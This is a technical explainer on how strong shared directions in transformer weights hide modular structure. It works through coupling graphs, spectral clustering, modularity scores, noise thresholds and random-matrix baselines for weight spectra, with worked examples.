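# Dominant shared directions in transformer weights and the detection of modules

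## What a module in transformer weights is, and why shared directions matter

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It turns each token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence into a list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers, the last of which predicts the next token. Most of the computation in the layers consists of multiplying the lists by large matrices of learned numbers, called weights. Because training sets the weights and nobody designs them by hand, researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network arrives at its predictions. This would be much easier if the network consisted of modules, which are groups of parts that interact mostly with one another, because researchers could then study one module at a time.

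One obstacle to finding modules is that trained transformers contain a few very strong directions that most of their parts share. In a graph with an edge wherever the weights connect two parts, these directions link almost every pair of parts. The graph therefore looks like a single mass whether or not there are weaker groupings within it.

### The residual stream and its units

At every token position a transformer keeps a running vector. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a favourite test subject because of its size, the vector has 768 entries. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this vector, the residual stream, as the channel through which all the layers communicate. It does no processing of its own. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the stream at position $i$ is a plain sum,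 which Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes as

$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_c \Delta_c(i)$$

Here $\mathrm{emb}(t_i)$ is the token's starting vector, $\mathrm{pos}(i)$ encodes its position (some models handle position differently), and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what component $c$ has added so far. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector.

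Two kinds of component read from and write to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions using four matrices, each of size 768 × 64 in GPT-2 small. The query and key matrices combine into $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$, and the number $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ scores how strongly position $i$ should draw on position $j$. The value and output matrices combine into $W_{OV} = W_O W_V^\top$, which turns the content at the chosen positions into what the head adds to the stream. Both products are 768 × 768, but each passes its input through only 64 numbers, so a head can use only a small part of the stream.

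A neuron in an MLP layer (the other kind of layer, which works on one position at a time) is simpler. It has only a read vector $r$ and a write vector $w$. It computes one number $a = r^\top x$, applies a fixed nonlinear function $g$, and adds $g(a)\,w$ to the stream. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons, and researchers look for modules among these units.

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, a unit can affect another many layers later. If the earlier unit writes through a matrix $W$ and the later one reads through a matrix $R$, the product $RW$ describes the direct connection between them. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. They are not stored in the model but can be computed from its weights.

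### Singular values

The tool for finding strong directions in a matrix is the singular value decomposition. It splits any matrix $M$ into a sum of rank-one terms:

$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

The vectors $v_k$ are input directions of length one, all at right angles to each other, and the $u_k$ are output directions with the same property. The singular values $\sigma_k$, ordered from the largest down, are gains. Each term does one simple thing: it measures how far the input points along $v_k$, multiplies by $\sigma_k$, and sends the result out along $u_k$. A small case:

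$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = 3\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + 1\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 3 and 1. Their squares add up to 10, the sum of the matrix's squared entries, so the first term accounts for nine tenths of that sum. Subtracting the first term leaves only the second, whose off-diagonal entries are negative. Those entries are positive in the original matrix because the first term outweighs the second there.

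A term or direction with such a large share is a dominant component. If most units read or write along it, it is also a shared component. A dominant component need not be shared, because a single head can have a very large gain along a direction that hardly any other unit uses.

Wang measures the connection between a writer and a reader with a coupling coefficient, $C = \|RW\|_F / (\|R\|_F \|W\|_F)$, where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In terms of singular directions it becomes

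$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

with $p_k$ the share of the reader's squared size on its $k$-th input direction, $q_\ell$ the share of the writer's on its $\ell$-th output direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ the angle between the two. If one turned either unit's directions at random, $C^2$ would average $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the stream.

The formula shows why shared directions are a problem. Suppose every unit in GPT-2 small put a tenth of its squared weight on one common direction. No term in the sum can be negative, so every pair would have a $C^2$ of at least 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, nearly eight times the chance level of 1/768, even if the rest of their weights were unrelated. A graph that kept every edge well above chance would therefore connect every pair of units.

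### Modules, and where to look for them

A module is a group of units coupled much more strongly to one another than to the rest. Put the coupling strengths in a table with one row and one column per unit, and modules may be hard to spot, because the order of the units is arbitrary. With four units A, B, C and D, the table might look like the matrix on the left. Listing the units as A, C, B, D gives the matrix on the right:

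$$\begin{pmatrix}9&1&8&1\\1&9&1&8\\8&1&9&1\\1&8&1&9\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}9&8&1&1\\8&9&1&1\\1&1&9&8\\1&1&8&9\end{pmatrix}$$

The large entries now fall into two square blocks, so the first matrix was block-diagonal up to reordering. With 144 heads there are too many orders to try, so algorithms search for good groupings, and scores such as the normalized cut and modularity measure how cleanly the groups separate. Wang ran one such algorithm on the head graph of GPT-2 small and got five communities.

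A transformer's weights can be changed in several ways without changing any output. A pattern that appears or disappears under these changes reflects only how the weights are written, so we need to rule out such patterns before trusting any blocks. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) describes these changes formally in order to align separately trained models.

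Neurons have the least freedom. Their order within a layer is arbitrary, since we can shuffle them as long as we shuffle their read and write vectors the same way. But we cannot freely mix them, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and this makes each neuron a real object. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on compressing models, notes that the weights cannot fully absorb a rotation of the neurons' shared space.

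Heads can also be reordered, because the layer adds up their outputs. Within a head, multiplying the value matrix by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and undoing this in the output matrix leaves $W_{OV}$ unchanged. The same can be done with the query and key matrices, leaving $W_{QK}$ unchanged, although *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out that the way a model encodes position can restrict the choice of matrix. Many recent models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position. According to *GaugeQuant*, the only rotations this allows on the query-key side are separate rotations in two-dimensional planes. A 64-dimensional head then has 32 free angles, compared with 2,016 for a general rotation. Rotary encoding does not restrict the value-output side. With or without this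 restriction, a head's 64 internal coordinates have no meaning individually, so Theus and colleagues describe each head by its two products, $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$.

The freedom to rotate the residual stream matters most for the search. If the whole stream is rotated, and every matrix that reads or writes it is rotated to match, the model computes the same function. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, states that the same rotation must apply to the embeddings, all the layers and the final output matrix. The normalization step before each layer must also be compatible with the rotation. RMSNorm, a common version, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation doesn't change. Learned scales on individual coordinates restrict which rotations are possible, so *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026), which keeps those scales as separate parameters,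 lists only reorderings of the stream's coordinates. Theus and colleagues first fold the scales into the neighbouring matrices, which allows any rotation.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the effect of rotating the residual stream in a trained model with RMSNorm. They multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation or its inverse. The test loss, about 3.02 beforehand, changed by far less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. They also trained a model with a different fixed rotation at every read and write, and it learned as well as the ordinary one.

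A block pattern in the raw coordinates of the residual stream could disappear under a rotation that has no effect on what the model does. The same rotation leaves the product $RW$ unchanged, because a rotation $Q$ turns $W$ into $QW$ and $R into $RQ^\top$, and $RQ^\top QW = RW$. We therefore have to look for blocks in the connections between units.

The coordinates of a trained model are still less arbitrary than this suggests. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah observed that a few of them hold values far larger than the rest, which a randomly oriented basis would almost never produce. After ruling out other explanations, they suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately and so treats the stored coordinates as special, but they did not claim to have proved it. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, argues that Adam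 is the cause.

### Three things that all look like "a big direction"

A spectral outlier is a singular value of a weight matrix that is clearly above the bulk, the range of singular values expected from a random matrix of the same size and variance. An outlier dimension is a residual stream coordinate whose values are far larger or more variable than those of other coordinates across many tokens. A massive activation is an extreme, nearly constant value in a few coordinates at a few tokens, usually the first.

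These can overlap, but they are not interchangeable. A large singular value may drive a coordinate to its extremes, and a huge value at one token can inflate a coordinate's variance over a whole text. However, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which held massive activations. Their effects also seem to differ. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025), outlier dimensions in many models push predictions directly towards frequent words, whereas massive activations act indirectly, by drawing attention to particular tokens.

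### Few channels or few modules?

A 2023 exchange on the forum LessWrong touched on what a few large directions would mean for modularity. *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling* (johnswentworth, 2023), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, contrasts systems where modules are scarce with systems where channels are scarce. Modules are scarce among twelve people in a tiny house, who know everything about one another because communication is easy and privacy is hard to come by. A few hundred fur trappers spread over half of Montana are each a module by default, but have few channels between them. Wentworth conjectured that neural networks typically start training with scarce channels, like the trappers.

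A commenter, MadHatter, guessed that an untrained transformer was closer to the crowded house, and tried to measure this by comparing GPT-2 small with a randomly initialized model of the same size. In reply, Wentworth suggested looking at the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of quantities varies together. (For a covariance matrix, the eigenvalues equal the singular values.) If one or three large values dominated, one or three main channels would touch nearly every node, and the nodes would be roughly independent once those channels were accounted for. If the values fell off slowly and no reordering made the matrix roughly block-diagonal, there would be few modules.

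MadHatter reported that the residual stream's covariance did have a few large eigenvalues, but did not accept the conclusion. MadHatter thought that every possible channel was open and that the channels merely tended to point in similar average directions. Wentworth answered that channels carrying highly correlated information are in effect one channel. As a second test, he proposed finding the approximate rank of the matrix of derivatives, which records how a small change at each upstream node alters each downstream node. He expected the result to agree with the covariance.

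It did not clearly do so. MadHatter computed this matrix, the Jacobian, from the first residual stream vector to the last, once for a single token and once for two tokens two positions apart. Many singular values were close to zero, but many others were not much below the largest. MadHatter had predicted essentially full rank and conceded that this was wrong, but maintained that the rank was not a small constant either. When the thread ended, the two were also using "channel" differently. MadHatter meant something like a subcircuit, a working part of the network, while Wentworth meant a body of shared information, whatever parts carry it.

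Neither measurement is strong evidence either way. MadHatter did not say whether the Jacobian came from the trained network or the freshly initialized one, and Wentworth's conjecture was about the latter. In the single-token case, the residual stream carries the starting vector forward by addition, so the Jacobian includes an identity matrix. We would therefore expect many singular values of similar size whatever the units do. That objection does not apply to the two-token case, but that measurement covers only one pair of positions.

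The covariance result is fragile for a different reason, namely that a few large eigenvalues may reflect a few extreme coordinates and be weak evidence of how computation is divided among heads and neurons. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two directions account for 50 to 90 percent of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large activations there, including the GPT-2 family. In models whose activations grow gradually, such as OLMo-1124-7B, reaching that share takes hundreds of directions. In GPT-2 small, the two coordinates with the largest values are 447 and 138. In five of the six models where Wang made the comparison, the plane of the top two such coordinates and the plane of greatest variance have a direction almost exactly in common. When Wang pooled the weights of all the heads instead of activations, weighting each matrix equally, the eigenvalues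 declined smoothly with no natural cutoff.

Only the conditional part of Wentworth's test still holds after the exchange. He asked what the nodes look like once the main channels are accounted for, which for a weight matrix means subtracting the shared component and examining the remainder. The remainder might have no structure, as it would if the units were otherwise independent, or it might contain blocks that the shared component had hidden.

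Looking for modules takes several steps, and their order matters. One first compares the singular values of the weight matrices with a random baseline, then identifies the coordinates and tokens where the extremes occur and traces them to particular weights. The next step is to delete the shared direction in a running model to test whether the model depends on it. If it does, the direction is part of the model's computation, even if it obscures other structure in a graph of the weights. One can then build the coupling graph of the units, subtract the shared component, and check that any remaining groups would not appear just as readily in a matrix with no structure.

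## How a shared component hides a block pattern: a worked example

Take a table of couplings among $n$ units that form two equal groups. Every pair of units has a coupling of $c$, and two units in the same group have an extra $a$ on top. The entries are therefore $a+c$ within a group and $c$ between groups. To keep the algebra short, the diagonal, where each unit meets itself, also holds $a+c$. With four units, $a=1$ and $c=10$, the table is

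$$\begin{pmatrix}11&11&10&10\\11&11&10&10\\10&10&11&11\\10&10&11&11\end{pmatrix}$$

Here $c$ stands for the shared component and $a$ for the modules. We constructed the whole example, including the modules, so we can check whether a method finds them. For the same reason, the example's numbers are not evidence about trained transformers.

### Two scores for a grouping

Both common scores start from the degree of a unit, $d_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$, which is the sum of its row in the coupling table $A$. The volume of a group is the sum of its members' degrees. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, define the normalized cut of a division into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ as

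$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

where $W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the edges from group $X_i$ to all other units. It is 0 when no edge leaves any group. If all units are equally coupled and the $k$ groups are of equal size, each group sends a share $(k-1)/k$ of its weight outside, so the n-cut is $k-1$. That makes 1 for two groups and 11 for twelve. For comparison, Filan and colleagues divided small, randomly initialized networks into twelve clusters and got n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4.

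Modularity compares the groups with chance. Newman, in *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices*, argues that it isn't enough for few edges to run between groups; there must be fewer than we would expect if the edges ignored the groups. His null model keeps the degree of every unit and otherwise places edges at random, so the expected weight between units $i$ and $j$ is $d_i d_j/2m$, where $2m$ is the sum of all the entries in the table. Modularity adds up the differences over pairs in the same group:

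$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same group}} \left(A_{ij} - \frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right)$$

Putting all units in one group gives $Q=0$. The score also has a known bias against small groups. According to *Quantum Community Detection for Data Analysis* (2026), merging two groups with $l$ internal edges each and a single edge between them raises $Q$ whenever $l < \sqrt{m/2}$. In a graph with $m = 20{,}000$ edges, merging two such groups raises $Q$ if each has fewer than 100 internal edges.

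In the two-group table every unit has degree $n(a+2c)/2$. The weight leaving a group is $n^2c/4$ and its volume is $n^2(a+2c)/4$, so each group contributes $c/(a+2c)$ to the n-cut. The share of weight inside groups is $(a+c)/(a+2c)$, compared with the half that the null model expects. Therefore

$$\text{n-cut} = \frac{2c}{a+2c}, \qquad Q = \frac{a}{2(a+2c)}$$

| Shared coupling | n-cut | Q |
|---|---|---|
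| $c=0$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| $c=a$ | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| $c=10a$ | 0.95 | 0.024 |

In the last row, both scores are close to those of a table with no groups (1 and 0), even though the extra coupling $a$ within groups is the same in every row.

### The second eigenvector still separates the groups

The coupling table is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so its eigenvalues are also its singular values. Only two of them are non-zero:

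$$A = n\left(c+\tfrac a2\right) u_1u_1^\top + \tfrac{na}{2}\, u_2u_2^\top$$

Every entry of $u_1$ is $1/\sqrt n$. The entries of $u_2$ are $+1/\sqrt n$ for units in the first group and $-1/\sqrt n$ for units in the second. The first term puts $c+a/2$ everywhere, and the second adds $a/2$ within groups and subtracts $a/2$ between them, so the sum is $c+a$ within groups and $c$ between them. Nadakuditi and Newman (2012), in *Graph spectra and the detectability of community structure in networks*, split the average adjacency matrix of a random two-community network in the same way.

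The shared coupling $c$ appears only in the first eigenvalue. When $c=10a$, the shared mode is 21 times as strong as the group mode, but the second eigenvector is the same as at $c=0$, and the signs of its entries still assign every unit to the correct group. The shared component dominates the scores but leaves the group information intact.

Spectral clustering can use this. Newman (2013), in *Spectral methods for network community detection and graph partitioning*, lets the two group labels take any real values, which makes the search for the best division tractable. With a suitable limit on the size of these values, maximizing $Q$ and minimizing the n-cut both give the second eigenvector of the table after each entry is divided by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. The relaxed $Q$ is half the corresponding eigenvalue. In our table that eigenvalue is $a/(a+2c)$, which gives the $Q$ found above.

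Newman's modularity matrix, $B_{ij} = A_{ij} - d_id_j/2m$, already subtracts the shared component. In our table the expected weight, $d_id_j/2m$, is $c+a/2$ for every pair, which is exactly what the shared mode contributes. The entries of $B$ are therefore $+a/2$ within groups and $-a/2$ between them, and do not depend on $c$. $Q$ still falls as $c$ rises, because it divides the sum of the within-group entries, $n^2a/4$, by the total weight, $n^2(a+2c)/2$. A low $Q$ can therefore mean weak modules, or modules of ordinary strength in a table with a lot of shared weight.

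Leaving out the diagonal would lower every eigenvalue of our table by $a+c$ and leave the eigenvectors unchanged. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, leave it out because it contains only each unit's similarity to itself.

In real networks, the groups sometimes appear in a later eigenvector than the second. When Newman applied the method to links between American political blogs, the second eigenvector had very large entries for a few heavily linked blogs and small, apparently random entries for the rest. It was unrelated to the left-right division, which appeared in the third.

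### Subtraction leaves plus and minus signs

If we subtract the top component from the table, the entries that remain are

$$+\tfrac a2 \ \text{ within groups}, \qquad -\tfrac a2 \ \text{ between groups}$$

The blocks are now obvious. In the four-unit case, the 11s have become 0.5 and the 10s −0.5. The negative entries mean only that the coupling between the two groups is below the table's average, not that the groups inhibit each other. MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2014), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, report a similar pattern in stock returns. After they removed noise and the market-wide component, groups of stocks were correlated internally and anti-correlated with each other.

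The positive and negative entries in each row of the remainder cancel, so all the degrees and volumes are zero, and both the n-cut and $Q$ would require dividing by zero. Taking absolute values easily avoids this, and many methods for building graphs from neural networks already do it. Filan and colleagues use the absolute value of each weight as the strength of an edge, and Lange and colleagues take absolute values of covariances and other measures of similarity. In our remainder, however, this turns every entry into $a/2$, so the table becomes uniform and no algorithm could recover the groups from it. Squaring the entries also makes the table uniform.

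We can avoid this by keeping the signs and reading the groups from the leading eigenvector of the remainder. Setting the negative entries to zero also works here, because it leaves two separate blocks, with an n-cut of 0 and a $Q$ of 0.5.

Two groups are the worst case for absolute values. With $k$ equal groups, the shared mode has strength $n(c+a/k)$ and there are $k-1$ group modes of strength $na/k$ each. Subtracting the shared mode leaves

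$$a\left(1-\tfrac1k\right) \ \text{ within groups}, \qquad -\tfrac ak \ \text{ between groups}$$

The absolute values of entries within groups are $k-1$ times as large as those between groups. The ratio is 1 for two groups, 2 for three and 11 for twelve. The modularity of the table of absolute values is $\tfrac12-\tfrac1k$, again for any $c$. With twelve groups and $c=10a$, $Q$ is about 0.008 before the subtraction and 0.42 afterwards, even without the signs. Twelve entirely separate groups would score 0.92. Someone who tests a procedure only on examples with many groups could therefore miss the mistake of discarding the signs.

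### When the strongest component is a module

Subtraction can also destroy a module. Suppose there is no shared coupling at all, and that the two groups have internal couplings of $2a$ and $a$:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2a & 0 \\ 0 & a\end{pmatrix} \quad \text{(each entry standing for a block of } \tfrac n2 \times \tfrac n2 \text{ units)}$$

The eigenvalues are $na$ and $na/2$. The top eigenvector is constant on the first group and zero on the second, so the top component is the stronger module. Subtracting this component is meant to reveal the table's two perfectly separate modules, but it deletes the stronger one, leaving one block of strength $a$ and $n/2$ units with no couplings.

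In this table the top component is dominant but not shared. We can't determine this from its eigenvalue, however large, so we need to look at the entries of its eigenvector. In the earlier table the entries were the same size for all $n$ units, but here they are zero for half of them.

Newman's null model does better in this case. The degrees are now $na$ in the strong group and $na/2$ in the weak one. The expected weights are $4a/3$ within the strong group, $a/3$ within the weak group and $2a/3$ between them. Subtracting these from the actual weights of $2a$, $a$ and 0 gives $+2a/3$ within both groups and $-2a/3$ between them, so both modules remain. Removing the top component and subtracting the null model's expectation give the same result when all units have the same degree, as in the first table, but can leave very different remainders when the degrees differ.

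### A shared direction that loads unevenly

A real shared direction may affect some units more than others. Suppose units in the first group load on it with strength $g$ and units in the second with strength $h$. The shared direction then adds $cg^2$ to couplings within the first group, $ch^2$ to couplings within the second, and $cgh$ to couplings between them. Both groups still have the same extra internal coupling $a$.

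The top eigenvector is now proportional to $g$ on the first group and $h$ on the second, with eigenvalue $\tfrac n2\left(a + c(g^2+h^2)\right)$. The second is proportional to $h$ on the first group and $-g$ on the second, with eigenvalue $na/2$. If $g$ and $h$ differ, neither eigenvector is purely shared or purely a contrast between the groups. Subtracting the top component also removes part of the modules, with more removed from the group with the larger loading.

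| Loadings $g:h$ | Share of the group contrast in the top eigenvector | Remainder within the first group | Remainder within the second group | Remainder between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0% | $0.5a$ | $0.5a$ | $-0.5a$ |
| 2 : 1 | 10% | $0.2a$ | $0.8a$ | $-0.4a$ |
| 3 : 1 | 20% | $0.1a$ | $0.9a$ | $-0.3a$ |
| 1 : 0 | 50% | $0$ | $a$ | $0$ |

The share in the second column is the squared overlap between the top eigenvector and $u_2$, the vector with opposite signs on the two groups. In the last row, the "shared" direction involves only the first group, so subtracting it removes that group's module, as in the table without shared coupling.

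None of these remainders depends on $c$. Without shared coupling, two groups of equal strength have equal eigenvalues, so any combination of their two modes is also an eigenvector. Even a very weak shared direction determines which combination is the leading eigenvector.

With $a=1$, $c=10$ and loadings of 2 and 1, the couplings are 41 within the first group, 11 within the second and 20 between them. Units in the second group are more strongly coupled to the first group than to one another, so they would not form a module under the plain definition. The signs of the second eigenvector still separate the two groups perfectly. After subtraction, the absolute values of the couplings are 0.2 within the first group and 0.4 between groups, so units in the first group now appear more strongly coupled to the second group than to one another.

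The modularity matrix $B$ for the same table has entries of about +0.55 within both groups and −0.55 between them. These values are equal in size because every row of $B$ adds up to zero and the two groups are equally large. With uneven loadings, subtracting the values predicted from the degrees therefore distorts this table less than subtracting its largest component.

### How strong the groups must be to show through noise

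So far the tables have contained only structure. We now add independent random noise with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ to each entry, keeping the table symmetric. For large $n$, the eigenvalues of the noise fill the range from $-2s\sqrt n$ to $2s\sqrt n$. This range is the bulk for a symmetric matrix.

Féral and Péché (2008), in *The largest eigenvalue of rank one deformation of large Wigner matrices*, study noise of this kind plus a constant added to every entry, which is the same as a uniform shared component. In the units used here, a component of strength $t$ produces an eigenvalue outside the bulk only if

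$$t > s\sqrt n$$

Above this threshold, the eigenvalue settles near $t + ns^2/t$. Below it, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk, where it would be without the component. The same condition applies to the group mode, because flipping the sign of every row and column that belongs to the second group turns the group mode into a uniform one and doesn't change the distribution of noise that is symmetric about zero.

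With $n=100$ and $s=1$, the threshold is 10 and the edge of the bulk is at 20. The group mode has strength $na/2 = 50a$, so the groups stand out only if $a$ is above 0.2. *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2009) also gives the squared overlap between the observed eigenvector and the true one, which is $1 - ns^2/t^2$ when the mode's strength $t$ is above the threshold and zero when it is below. If the rest of the observed eigenvector is random, we can use the overlap to estimate how many of its signs should be right.

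| $a$ | Strength of group mode | Eigenvalue | Squared overlap | Units in the right group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 20 (edge of bulk) | 0 | 50% (chance) |
| 0.2 | 10 | 20 (edge of bulk) | 0 | 50% (chance) |
| 0.3 | 15 | 21.7 | 0.56 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 29 | 0.84 | 99% |

These limits are for very large tables, so with 100 units we should expect a blurred transition. Still, 87% is a good result when the difference between the two kinds of coupling is less than a third of the noise in any single entry. The method works because the strength of the group mode grows in proportion to $n$, while the noise grows only in proportion to $\sqrt n$.

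The condition does not depend on the shared coupling $c$. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that when several components are present, each has to pass the threshold on its own strength. So for a fixed amount of noise, a larger shared component does not make the groups harder to recover from the eigenvectors. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (2011) establishes a similar threshold for rectangular matrices, the usual shape of a weight matrix.

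In many networks, though, the noise increases with the total weight. Nadakuditi and Newman consider networks in which each edge is either present or absent at random, so that more edges bring more random variation. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be $n$ times the probability of an edge within a group, and $c_{\text{out}}$ the same for pairs in different groups. For two equal groups, the communities are detectable only if

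$$c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}} > \sqrt{2(c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}})}$$

The difference must exceed 10 if units have 25 edges on average, and 20 if they have 100. In this case, adding edges that ignore the groups makes the groups harder to find, and subtracting the average of those edges afterwards does not remove the variation they added. A shared component therefore makes groups harder to find if the noise grows with it, and otherwise only lowers the scores.

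Nadakuditi and Newman compared this threshold with the one from an analysis of the statistically optimal method and found that the two match, so no other practical method should succeed where the modularity matrix fails. Their calculation assumes that units have many edges. Böttcher, Porter and Fortunato (2026) note in *Graph energy as a measure of community detectability in networks* that spectral methods fail sooner on sparse graphs, because the eigenvalues that correspond to the communities can be lost in the bulk of the spectrum.

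Groups are also harder to detect in noise when there are more of them. With $k$ equal groups and fixed noise, each group mode has strength $na/k$, so $a$ must exceed $ks/\sqrt n$. For 100 units and $s=1$, that threshold is 0.2 for two groups, 0.5 for five and 1 for ten. Two groups are therefore the easiest case to detect in noise, even though they are the hardest case when taking absolute values.

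Noise also makes setting negative entries to zero less effective. With $a=0.3$, $s=1$ and Gaussian noise, subtracting the shared component exactly leaves entries that average +0.15 within groups and −0.15 between them. Setting the negative entries to zero changes these averages to about 0.48 and 0.33, because only the positive half of the noise is left. This creates a new shared component that makes up most of the weight in the table, and $Q$ for the true groups is only about 0.09. Keeping the signs avoids creating this component.

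All of these thresholds assume that the noise has no extreme entries. Féral and Péché require its higher moments to grow no faster than those of a Gaussian. A few very large entries could produce eigenvalues outside the bulk, much as the most heavily linked sites did in Newman's network of blogs, so an outlying eigenvalue would not have to come from a shared component or a module.

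## Measuring the singular value spectrum of a weight matrix

We knew how strong the noise was in the worked example because we had added it, but nobody knows this for a trained weight matrix. Researchers therefore compare the trained matrix's singular values with those of a purely random matrix of the same shape, and attribute a value to training if a random matrix would almost never produce it.

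### Counting the values above the bulk

Let $W$ have $n$ rows and $m$ columns, with $n \ge m$ (if not, transpose it, which leaves the singular values unchanged). If the entries are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the singular values of a large $W$ follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, use a form of the law that is equivalent to

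$$P(\nu) = \frac{1}{\pi \sigma^2 m\, \nu}\sqrt{(\nu_+^2-\nu^2)(\nu^2-\nu_-^2)}, \qquad \nu_\pm = \sigma(\sqrt n \pm \sqrt m)$$

between the two edges $\nu_-$ and $\nu_+$, and zero outside them. This range is the bulk.

The key matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, make a convenient example because each is 4096 × 1024. The square roots are 64 and 32, so the bulk runs from $32\sigma$ to $96\sigma$. Measuring such a matrix takes four steps:

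1. Fold the learned scales of the preceding normalization step into the matrix. Do not subtract the mean of the entries, because an equal offset in every entry is itself a rank-one component, and possibly the shared one.
2. Estimate $\sigma$ and divide the matrix by $\sigma\sqrt n$. For the key matrix this puts the edges at 0.5 and 1.5.
3. Compute the singular values.
4. Count those above the upper edge, with a small margin for chance.

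The second step is the hard one because the standard deviation of all the entries includes whatever training has added to the noise. If the outliers held 20 percent of the key matrix's squared size, the standard deviation of the noise alone would be 0.89 times the overall one. The true upper edge would then be at 86 overall standard deviations instead of 96, and we would miss any outliers in between.

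A head's behavior depends on its query and key matrices only through their product $W_{QK}$, so the singular values of each matrix partly reflect how that product is split between them. The singular values of $W_{QK}$ avoid this problem, but those of a product of two random matrices do not follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. The baseline therefore has to come from simulation, for example by shuffling the entries of both matrices and multiplying them again.

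### Choosing the threshold

*Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) compares two ways of estimating $\sigma$. Bulk eigenvalue matching analysis (BEMA) ignores the top and bottom 20 percent of the singular values and finds the $\sigma$ for which the Marchenko–Pastur law best matches the rest. Gaussian broadening replaces each singular value with a small bell curve, adds up the curves, and fits the Marchenko–Pastur density to the total.

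They also added a margin to the edge, based on the Tracy–Widom distribution, which describes how the largest singular value of a random matrix fluctuates. For our key matrix, a margin with a 10 percent false alarm rate would raise the threshold only from $96\sigma$ to $96.1\sigma$, so an error in $\sigma$ matters much more.

A third rule, by Gavish and Donoho, instead minimizes the squared error of the matrix rebuilt from the kept components. For this shape, it would put the threshold at about $112\sigma$. Components slightly above the bulk may be real, but noise distorts their singular vectors so much that including them increases the error. Nishikawa and colleagues mention this rule but did not test it.

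Their test networks were small image classifiers: a three-layer perceptron and versions of LeNet and AlexNet. The two estimates of $\sigma$ led to similar counts of singular values above the threshold:

| Layer and training data | Singular values | BEMA | Gaussian broadening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, first layer, MNIST | 1,024 | 51 | 47 |
| Perceptron, first layer, CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 226 | 260 |
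| LeNet, first fully connected layer, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 138 | 117 |
| AlexNet, first fully connected layer, CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 10 | 10 |

They scored each threshold by estimating the squared overlap between the observed singular vectors and those of the underlying signal, giving more weight to singular values further above the threshold. For the perceptron's first layer on CIFAR-10, the two scores were also nearly equal, at 0.969 and 0.971. When they compressed LeNet by discarding everything below one threshold or the other, its test accuracy was 76.3 percent in both cases.

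The score cannot show whether the noise model is wrong, because it relies on the same model and the same estimate of $\sigma$. The agreement in test accuracy is better evidence, but it comes from networks the researchers chose because an earlier statistical test had rejected a heavy tail in them. They also trained every network with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam. The choice between these two estimates therefore seems to matter little when the Marchenko–Pastur law fits the bulk well, but in language models it often fits badly.

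### Spectra of language models by matrix type

Staats and colleagues compared the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law. In all three models, the query matrices had larger outliers than the attention output matrices, which were close to the random baseline. The table gives the random range for each matrix in Llama-3.1-8B and what they found in its tenth layer.

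| Matrix | Shape | Random range | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4096 × 4096 | 0 to $128\sigma$ | A small number of values above the range |
| Key, value | 4096 × 1024 | $32\sigma$ to $96\sigma$ | Values above and below the range |
| Attention output | 4096 × 4096 | 0 to $128\sigma$ | No strong outliers |
| MLP gate, up | 14336 × 4096 | $56\sigma$ to $184\sigma$ | Values above and below the range |
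| MLP down | 14336 × 4096 | $56\sigma$ to $184\sigma$ | No small outliers |

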